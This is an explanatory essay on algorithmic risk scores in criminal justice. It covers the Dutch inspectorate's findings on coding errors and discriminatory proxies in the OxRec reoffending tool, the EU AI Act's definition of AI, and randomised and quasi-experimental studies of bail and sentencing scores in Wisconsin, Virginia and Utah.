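Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a method the statistician David Cox devised in the 1970s to estimate patients' chances of survival. It calculates how strongly each fact about a person is linked to how soon an event occurs, in this case a new offence.

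Each answer adds a number to the person's total or subtracts one. For violent reoffending, misusing drugs adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A standard Cox model converts the total *L* into a chance of reoffending within a given period:

*P* = 1 − *S*^exp(*L*),

where *S* is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend in that period.

The Dutch version has 13 inputs: sex, age, length of imprisonment, current and earlier violent convictions, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. It estimates the chance of any new offence and of a violent one within one year and within two years. For general reoffending, a chance below 30 per cent counts as low risk, 30 to 50 per cent as medium and above 50 per cent as high. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 per cent.

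Three organisations share probation work in the Netherlands, and together they used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. When a prosecutor or court asks for advice on a suspect, a probation officer gathers information about nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, money and friends, and then fills in OxRec. The software copies the result into the report and immediately prompts the officer to enter their own final rating. Officers may depart from OxRec if they give reasons. Their advice can affect the sentence a prosecutor asks for and a judge's decision on prison, early release or conditions such as treatment. The inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published judgments.

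### What the inspectors found in the code

The inspection lasted from January to October 2025. The inspectors read the source code, its version history and the design documents, and compared them with the published research. They also studied training material and interviewed managers, outside experts and five probation officers. They found three programming errors, all dating from 2018.

OxRec has separate formulas for prisoners and for people who are not in prison. In the worst error, the software applied each formula to the wrong group, so its estimates were too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.

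The software also treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. By luck, the two mistakes cancelled out for these people, because the swap gave them the prisoners' formula. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong one. The inspectors sensibly recommend checking the software again after every change.

The remaining error concerned drug users. In the formula for general reoffending, the published weight for drug misuse is 0.571, but the software used 0.512. In a standard Cox model, that would reduce a correct estimate of 51 per cent to about 49, which would move a person from high risk to medium.

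Someone could have found these mistakes without new research by calculating scores for a dozen invented people from the published formula and comparing them with the software's results. A suspect's lawyer could have done the same with the percentages in a client's report, though few lawyers would have thought of it. Eric Loomis could not check his COMPAS score because the company kept the formula secret. The Dutch case shows that publishing a formula does not expose such mistakes unless someone compares it with the program.

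### Weights from another country

Before adopting OxRec, the probation service had asked its developers to test it. They used data on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, and found that the formula greatly overestimated how many would reoffend. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The test covered only the formula, so it could not have caught errors in the software that officers later used.

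The developers responded by multiplying everyone's estimate by the same factor, so that the average matched the Dutch reoffending rate. This can correct the average but still leave individuals with the wrong estimate. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and 40 per cent of each reoffend, but the formula predicts 60 per cent for the first and 40 per cent for the second. Multiplying both predictions by 0.8 gives 48 and 32 per cent. The average is now correct, but the first group's estimate is too high and the second's is too low.

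The Inspectorate objects that the weights are still based on Swedish prisoners from two decades ago, while officers apply them to Dutch suspects who have not been convicted. The definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs also changed. In the Swedish data, a person counted as working if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. The service could have recalculated the weights from the data it had collected since 2018, but it never did.

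The original formula had two further inputs that the Dutch version handles oddly. One is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The developers had no Dutch data on it, so the software scores everyone as if they had no such illness, and an officer who knows that someone has one can't enter it. The formula therefore underestimates the risk that people with such an illness will reoffend, and a court may be less likely to order the supervision or treatment they need.

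The other input is migration background, which the service left out because Article 1 of the Dutch constitution forbids discrimination on such grounds. The software still gives everyone 30.75 per cent of its weight, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. This treats people equally regardless of origin, as the service wanted. But the inspectors object that all the weights depend on one another, so removing an input properly means recalculating the remaining weights.

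### How often the score was wrong

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the published formula, adjusted for the Netherlands, and once the way the probation service's software did. The two percentages never matched exactly, but the difference was often too small to change the risk category.

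| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error when the estimate was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when the estimate was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

About 21 per cent of the combinations therefore had the wrong category for general reoffending and about 6 per cent for violent reoffending. The estimate was too low in 75 per cent of combinations for general reoffending and 58 per cent for violent reoffending. The errors were smaller for violent reoffending because the two swapped formulas differ less there.

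Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), instead says that the errors affected "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". This is probably a loose rounding of 21 per cent, but it might count combinations with at least one wrong category, general or violent, since that share must lie between 21 and 27 per cent. In a parliamentary exchange, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the MP Struijs asked about "a quarter" of cases, and Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, replied with the figures of 21 and 6 per cent.

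The inspectors counted every combination of answers once, however rare it is among actual suspects, so neither figure is a share of real cases or recommendations. Multiplying 21 per cent by 43,500 assessments gives over 9,000 wrong categories a year, but the true number could be much higher or lower.

The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. OxRec's question about imprisonment has four answers, three of which mean six months or more. A list of all combinations therefore probably includes a much larger share of long-term prisoners than officers see in practice. The swap lowered these prisoners' scores and raised those of people outside prison. Overestimates may therefore have been far more common among real suspects than in the table.

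The "correct" scores are also open to question. The inspectors counted the two missing inputs as an error, so they seem to have treated a score that uses migration background as correct. In some of the 21 per cent, the software may therefore have departed from the original formula for a good legal reason.

These doubts apply to the estimate of how many people were put in the wrong category, not to whether the software was defective. To get the actual number, the service would have to run its stored answers through a corrected program.

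### Nobody in charge of checking

No person or committee at the probation service was responsible for maintaining its algorithms. Knowledge of them was spread across the three organisations, which had no schedule for testing predictions and too few software tests to catch the errors. European privacy law required a formal assessment of the risks of profiling people in this way. The service had assessed its advisory work as a whole, but that assessment did not mention the algorithms.

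Nobody meant to give suspects the wrong score, but the probation service was still at fault for going seven years without a proper check. A hospital that never tested the scales it used to set patients' doses would be at fault even if the scales turned out to be accurate. The service also put other people at risk. A suspect with an inflated score might face a harsher recommendation, and a victim might suffer because a dangerous person's score was too low. An annual outside review, like the one that exposed wrong points in the American PATTERN tool, would have given the service a chance to find the problem early.

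The service also uses three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences: STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. Their software had no such errors, but only STATIC-99R had been tested on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995 to 2002. Its labels can also mislead, because "high" risk means at least a 19.6 per cent chance of reoffending on STATIC-99R but more than a 50 per cent chance of general reoffending on OxRec. For STATIC-99R, the software shows officers the label but not the percentage.

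### Neighbourhood and income

In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck objected to OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score. People with a migration background are concentrated in certain districts, so the score can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Dekker (2020), then minister for legal protection, replied that the score selected by socio-economic status, not by ethnicity or origin.

That reply does not address indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, of whom 600 have a migration background in the first and 100 in the second. A rule that raises everyone's score in the first district affects 600 of the 700 people with a migration background (86 per cent), but only 400 of the 1,300 others (31 per cent).

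The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, lists neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. It still allows an organisation to use them if they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists, and the benefits outweigh the harm to individuals and society. The organisation must also monitor the results continuously. The inspectors concluded that the probation service had met none of the necessary safeguards, and that its use of neighbourhood and income was therefore unlawful. They did not measure whether people with a migration background received higher scores than they should have.

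The service defended the neighbourhood score by saying it changed estimates by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. Such a small effect makes the score harder to justify, because an input that hardly affects the prediction can't improve it much. Nobody knows how much income contributes, since the service never compared OxRec with a version that leaves it out.

In a separate exchange, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary agreed that ignoring facts linked to reoffending could make estimates less realistic. He said the service would remove a variable only if it led to unjustified discrimination. That position is reasonable, but applying it requires the comparison that the service failed to make.

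Calculating new weights, as the inspectors recommend, could make the proxy problem worse. The original weights for neighbourhood and income were adjusted for migration background, because the Swedish data included it. If the service fits a new model without that input, the weights for neighbourhood and income may grow to capture some of its predictive power. The service therefore needs to decide what to do about the proxies before it retrains the model.

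### The pause and the missing individual cases

The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings came out. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government told parliament that officers would still assess the risk of reoffending, but without OxRec and with a colleague checking their work. The service had already corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025.

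The inspectors had warned the service's directors in July 2025, about seven months before the pause. At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec about 25,000 times in that time. Van Bruggen said that stopping sooner would have been irresponsible, because many officers needed new working arrangements to keep their advice reliable. Such changes do take time, but the service could at least have warned readers of its reports that the percentages were wrong.

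The government regretted the errors but said it could not establish whether they had led to different advice, let alone different court decisions. It argued that advice always depends on human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. That is true of most individual cases, but if the service kept people's answers, it could find out whose risk category was wrong and tell those who may have suffered as a result. When Coenradie asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier sentence because of an algorithm, Van Bruggen answered no, which is little comfort if nobody has looked for such cases.

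Human judgement was also less independent of OxRec than the government implied. Officers' final ratings matched OxRec's in 78 per cent of cases, though many might have matched without it. In a training podcast, officers heard that their own judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin. They also heard that if they rated a risk medium and OxRec rated it low, they could check whether OxRec's estimate was within a point or two of medium. That check assumed too much precision, because the average error for general reoffending was about five or six points. Officers interviewed by the Inspectorate said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and sometimes settled doubtful cases, although some stressed that they could depart from it.

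Officials at the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wrote in an internal note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial.

The government wants to use OxRec again because it believes that responsible use makes advice more efficient and consistent. The argument has some merit, since two officers may judge the same suspect differently and seldom learn who was right. But consistency is worth having only once somebody has checked that the answers are right, because software can repeat the same error in many cases. OxRec's swapped formulas affected people across the country for seven years, whereas an officer's mistake affects one suspect at a time.

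Before officers can use OxRec again, the service must verify the whole program, complete a privacy assessment and investigate possible discrimination. It has also promised to set up proper oversight and a plan for regular evaluation. Van Bruggen told parliament in March to expect an update in autumn 2026 that would also cover how any changes to the algorithms affect public safety.

### What European law requires

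The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person. The Inspectorate concluded that OxRec falls outside the ban because an officer also considers other information before giving a final rating. The officer's independence is therefore legally important, so a podcast that discourages officers from trusting their own judgement creates a legal risk as well as a practical one. A rule like Louisiana's, under which a score alone can bar a prisoner from applying for parole, would be much harder to defend under the Act.

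Systems that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending are lawful but count as high-risk. They must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, and their operators must manage the risks. Several of these duties address what went wrong with OxRec.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as assessing offenders. Public bodies have longer for systems they already use, and the inspectors gave the probation service until 2 August 2030 to meet most of the requirements for OxRec. A rebuilt version might have to comply sooner, because the Act's transitional rules allow less time for systems whose design changes significantly.

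### Whether a formula counts as AI

The probation service maintains that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while officers use it. If that were right, neither the ban nor the high-risk duties would apply. The service's inspectors disagree, and Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) examine the arguments on both sides in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*

They reject the service's reason. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after its release, so adapting is optional. Developers train most machine-learning systems in use on past cases and then leave them unchanged.

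The Act does require that a system be able to "infer" how to produce its predictions, and it is harder to decide whether OxRec can. The inspectors say it can, because its weights came from data that recorded which Swedish prisoners had reoffended. Computer scientists call learning from past cases with known outcomes "supervised machine learning".

The European Commission's guidelines exclude very simple predictions, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues think OxRec is too complex for that exception, since no rule of thumb could match the way it combines its inputs.

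They take more seriously another objection, that Cox regression is statistics rather than AI because people decide which facts to include and how they can combine, and the computer only calculates the weights. A neural network can also learn how facts combine, for instance that young suspects with many convictions form a distinct group. But naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only calculates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. The label seems to depend partly on who is using the method and why. Statisticians traditionally want to explain relationships, while machine learning is meant to predict new cases, and OxRec was built to predict.

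The Commission favours a broad definition of AI in its guidelines, but these are not binding. Bijlsma and colleagues consider a narrower definition defensible too. They do not choose between the two, and expect the EU's Court of Justice to decide. A broad definition could turn the AI Act into a law on statistics and affect schools, banks and hospitals that use similar formulas, but a narrow one could leave people unprotected against scores that affect their freedom, even though the Act expressly lists such scores as high-risk.

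For reoffending, the broad reading seems better. Many of the scores that courts and prisons use are fairly simple formulas, and without them this part of the Act would cover much less. The Dutch algorithm was simple too, and a programming mistake still affected suspects. The effects on other fields are a fair reason for caution, but lawmakers could address them by narrowing the list of high-risk uses instead of the definition of AI.

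Bijlsma and colleagues also doubt the inspectors' view that the three tools for sexual offences are not AI because people invented their rules. Those tools give each answer a whole number of points, but the points came from statistical research, much as OxRec's weights did. Officers can work out some risk scores on paper. The Act would not cover those scores because no machine is involved, but an officer who adds up the points wrongly can still do the same harm.

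## Trials of whether risk scores improve judges' decisions

A correctly calculated risk score doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Officials may ignore it, or the risk may already be obvious to them from the file, for example when it lists six recent convictions. They may also cite the score only when it supports what they already wanted to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny who cited scores selectively before trial to justify punitive decisions.

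To learn whether a risk score improves judges' decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it. Checking the score against later arrests, as researchers did with COMPAS, isn't enough. Preferably, they would use random assignment, as in the Therabot trial, to decide which cases get the score.

### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score for the first hearing after an arrest, when a judge decides whether the person can go home to await trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, funded its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions use it. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or sex. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and flags people at high risk of a new violent offence.

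Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these ratings into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. The rules reflect how much risk local officials will accept, so people with the same ratings can get different recommendations in different counties.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges in real criminal cases. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the risk ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. In the other cases, the judge still had a police officer's account of the arrest and the lawyers' statements.

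Judges mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. The researchers then recorded missed court dates, new offences and new violent offences.

Early analyses covered 1,891 people, about 40 per cent of the cases eventually enrolled. The table gives the counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

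| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Judges who saw the score agreed with the recommendation 76 per cent of the time, but judges who did not see it agreed 70 per cent of the time. A high rate of agreement, like the one between Dutch officers and OxRec, is therefore weak evidence that a score influences anyone. There were 705 signature bonds in each group, because the score made judges more lenient with some people and harsher with others.

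Officials heard the final results in January 2024, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, found that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. It did not change the rates of new offences, violent offences or missed court dates, the number of days people spent in jail, or measures of racial fairness.

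The same judges handled cases with and without the risk score, so the trial may understate the effect of introducing the score in a court that had never used it. A judge who sees the printout in half of her cases may learn which facts matter and apply that lesson to the other half.

### What nobody learns about people in jail

The researchers also wanted to know whether judges made fewer mistakes when they had the score. But when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have offended if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine whose outcomes can be checked.

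In a hypothetical example, a tool labels 50 of 100 defendants high risk. The judge knows things the tool's designers left out, and she jails 35 people, 27 of whom would have offended.

| | All 100 defendants, if released | The 65 whom the judge released |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and offend | 30 | 6 |
| Labelled low risk | 50 | 45 |
| Labelled low risk and offend | 10 | 7 |
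| Positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 54% |

Researchers can see only the right-hand column, so they would report that the high-risk label is correct 30 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60. The label looks less reliable than it is because the judge was good at picking out dangerous people to jail. If she had mostly jailed harmless people whom the tool labelled high risk, the label would have looked more reliable than it was. Cash bail creates a similar problem, because researchers can't see how people who paid it and went home would have behaved on a signature bond.

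Randomisation solves part of the problem by making the two groups alike on average, so about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gives each of these people either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. If the share who get the bond rises by one percentage point, the share who get unnecessary bail must fall by one point, although nobody can directly count the people who got unnecessary bail.

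In Imai and colleagues' published counts, 52.4 per cent of the group without the score received a signature bond and committed no new offence, compared with 53.1 per cent of the group with it, so unnecessary bail fell by an estimated 0.7 points. The share who received a signature bond and did offend fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. The two kinds of mistake together fell by less than two points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so chance could easily explain the difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement for any of the three outcomes. These early figures make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a modest one.

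### The score without the judge

Even with randomisation, researchers can't fully determine whether the county would do better to follow the score automatically, because no defendant in the trial had bail set that way. They can only work out a range of possible answers from the cases where the judge and the recommendation disagreed.

For violent offences, even at the most favourable end of that range, following the score's recommendations would have led to more mistakes than the judges made. Among the 943 people whose judges did not see the score, 195 received a signature bond although the recommendation was cash bail. At most 36 of them committed a violent offence, because only 36 of all 705 people with signature bonds did. Following the recommendation for these 195 people would therefore have corrected at most 36 mistakes and caused at least 159 new ones. For another 89 people, the judge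 set cash bail although the recommendation was a signature bond, and nobody knows whether they would have committed a violent offence if they had received one. Even if the recommendation was right about all 89, following it in every case would have led to at least 34 more mistakes than the judges made.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use a more refined version of this method. They conclude that following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, particularly for non-white people, without significantly reducing missed offences. They also had Llama 3, an early language model from Meta, decide the same cases, and it was harsher than the judges too.

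These comparisons count an unnecessary bail and a missed violent offence as equally bad, which few people would accept. The researchers estimate that the judges clearly did better than the score if an unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent offence. If it is only a tenth as bad, the data don't show which is preferable. The score was not clearly better at any relative weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

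The comparison is also partly a test of Dane County's rules, since a county could use the same ratings and recommend cash bail less often. In a later trial of the PSA in Utah, the judges were harsher than the recommendations. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that Utah judges who did not see the score set cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7 per cent of all cases, compared with 46.1 per cent for judges who saw it. Where judges are this strict, a score might do more good by leading them to release more people than by improving their predictions.

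### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. A low score led to a recommendation that a nonviolent offender avoid jail or prison, while a high score allowed a longer sentence for a sex offender. Judges could disregard the scores in either case.

Megan Stevenson, the economist who criticised Louisiana's parole score, and Jennifer Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). They compared people just above and just below a cut-off, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for a sentence without jail or prison received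 one.

Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders eligible for scoring with ineligible offenders, before and after the scores were introduced, to measure the overall effect. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. If the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, this shift in sentencing should have reduced crime. They found no robust evidence that crime fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

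One explanation is that judges deliberately departed from the scores for young people. Being young raises a risk score substantially, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
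| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

A judge may understand the risk that a 19-year-old with a high score will reoffend and still be lenient because she thinks he deserves less punishment. A later arrest wouldn't show that she was wrong about what he deserves. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier researchers mistook such choices for errors and therefore expected too much from algorithms. They cite a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others, which suggested that letting an algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without increasing the jail population. That estimate assumes that judges follow the algorithm's recommendations.

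Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether imprisonment made high scorers more likely to reoffend, which would have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up, but found no evidence that it did. A more plausible explanation is that the scores predicted reoffending only weakly. Even under ideal conditions, their models explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending, although they could still sort many people into higher-risk and lower-risk groups.

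Judges' departures from the scores were much harder to defend when they involved race than when they spared young defendants. The study found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, although it could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities did grow in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the same scores.

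The sex offender score could only authorise longer sentences, yet it led to shorter sentences overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover. Many judges they interviewed mentioned the consequences a judge faces for releasing someone who reoffends, and a lenient judge could at least point to a low score.

In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

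### Two defendants with the same risk

The PSA estimates what a person will do if released, but not whether cash bail would change that, which a judge also needs to know. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which estimate what is likely to happen under each decision. They sort defendants into four groups according to whether a new arrest would follow release, cash bail, both or neither.

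In an invented example, Carl and Owen each have a 40 per cent chance of a new arrest within two years if released, and neither could afford bail. Carl gets into trouble with one group of friends, and a few weeks in jail would probably separate him from them. Owen has a warehouse job that keeps him busy, which he would lose if he were jailed. The table describes 100 people like Carl and 100 people like Owen.

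| When a new arrest would follow | Name of the group | People like Carl | People like Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| After neither decision | Safe | 55 | 45 |
| Only after release | Preventable | 35 | 10 |
| Only after cash bail | Backlash | 5 | 15 |
| After either decision | Hopeless | 5 | 30 |
| **Arrested again if released** | | **40** | **40** |
| **Arrested again if given cash bail** | | **10** | **45** |

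Carl and Owen would get the same risk score, but cash bail prevents 30 arrests among 100 people like Carl and causes five extra arrests among 100 people like Owen.

Bail also harms the defendant and costs the public money, so preventing some arrests isn't enough to justify it. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a new arrest after release, *p*₁ the chance after cash bail, and *c* the harm of bail itself as a fraction of the harm of a new offence. If an offence is equally bad after either decision, bail does more good than harm when

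*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *c*.

Suppose *c* is 0.2. For Carl, the left side is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so bail is worthwhile. For Owen, it is −0.05, so bail would be harmful even if *c* were 0. A judge who considers only risk in effect assumes that bail always works, so she checks whether *p*₀ is greater than *c* and would set bail for both men.

Imai and colleagues' method can also give weight to regret. People in the "safe" and "preventable" groups both stay out of trouble when they receive cash bail, so their records look the same, but only those in the "safe" group suffered needlessly. Officials can count that as a worse result.

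Triage scores are much harder to build than risk scores. A judge can't both release a person and set bail for them, so researchers can't compare the two results or tell which group the person belongs to. They can estimate averages by comparing similar people whom judges treated differently, but only if they know everything that influenced the judges. Imai and colleagues think this is plausible in Utah, where judges decide from written files without a hearing and the researchers obtained those files. Their paper sets out a method but does not build a score for any court.

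A good triage score could still be unfair. Carl and Owen are equally likely to offend, but Carl would go to jail and Owen would go home, largely because Owen has a job to lose. People without work or a stable home often have less to lose from being jailed, so a court that followed such scores might jail poor people more often.

### The Norfolk study

Harvard Impact Labs' *Triage Scores* describes plans to build and test such scores at two sites. Philadelphia Legal Assistance, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, wants to identify the child custody cases that clients can win only with a lawyer's individual attention. A mistake could seriously harm a parent, but at least the organisation is using the score to distribute help. In Norfolk, Virginia, prosecutors will use a score when deciding whether to offer a plea bargain, in which a defendant admits guilt, usually in return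 for a lighter charge or sentence.

According to WVTF's *Norfolk prosecutors partner with Harvard to test new AI tool*, Norfolk's city council accepted $38,251 from Harvard for a part-time analyst in the prosecutors' office. The analyst will compile case data during a 24-month study, the researchers will build a score from the data, and testing will follow. The researchers want to know whether offering a defendant a plea bargain makes reoffending more likely, less likely or neither. Ramin Fatehi, the city's chief prosecutor, says plea agreements resolve more than 90 per cent of American criminal cases.

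Choosing which outcome to measure is a problem in these studies. A plea bargain settles guilt without a trial, and an innocent person may accept one for fear of a longer sentence. If researchers measure only reoffending, they would count that bargain as a success as long as the person committed no crime afterwards.

Fatehi told WVTF that no outside body will oversee how his office uses the recommendations. "My office and I are the safeguards ourselves," he said, as they are in cases without such a tool. He promised that staff would assess each victim and defendant individually rather than follow the output mechanically. He has a point, because prosecutors already decide with little supervision who gets a plea offer, and a study with published findings may reveal more about those decisions than anyone knows now.

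But a prosecutor is one side in the case, and sentencing in Virginia has shown that officials can apply the same score differently to Black and white defendants. The Dutch probation service also relied on its officers' judgement, and none of them noticed in seven years that the software was wrong.

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) gives defendants some protection. It requires a human to make decisions about prosecution and preserves existing legal rights to challenge an AI recommendation. But it does not require prosecutors to disclose that they used AI, and defendants can't challenge a score they don't know about. Fatehi's office could fix this without an oversight body by giving defence lawyers the score and the facts behind it with each plea offer.
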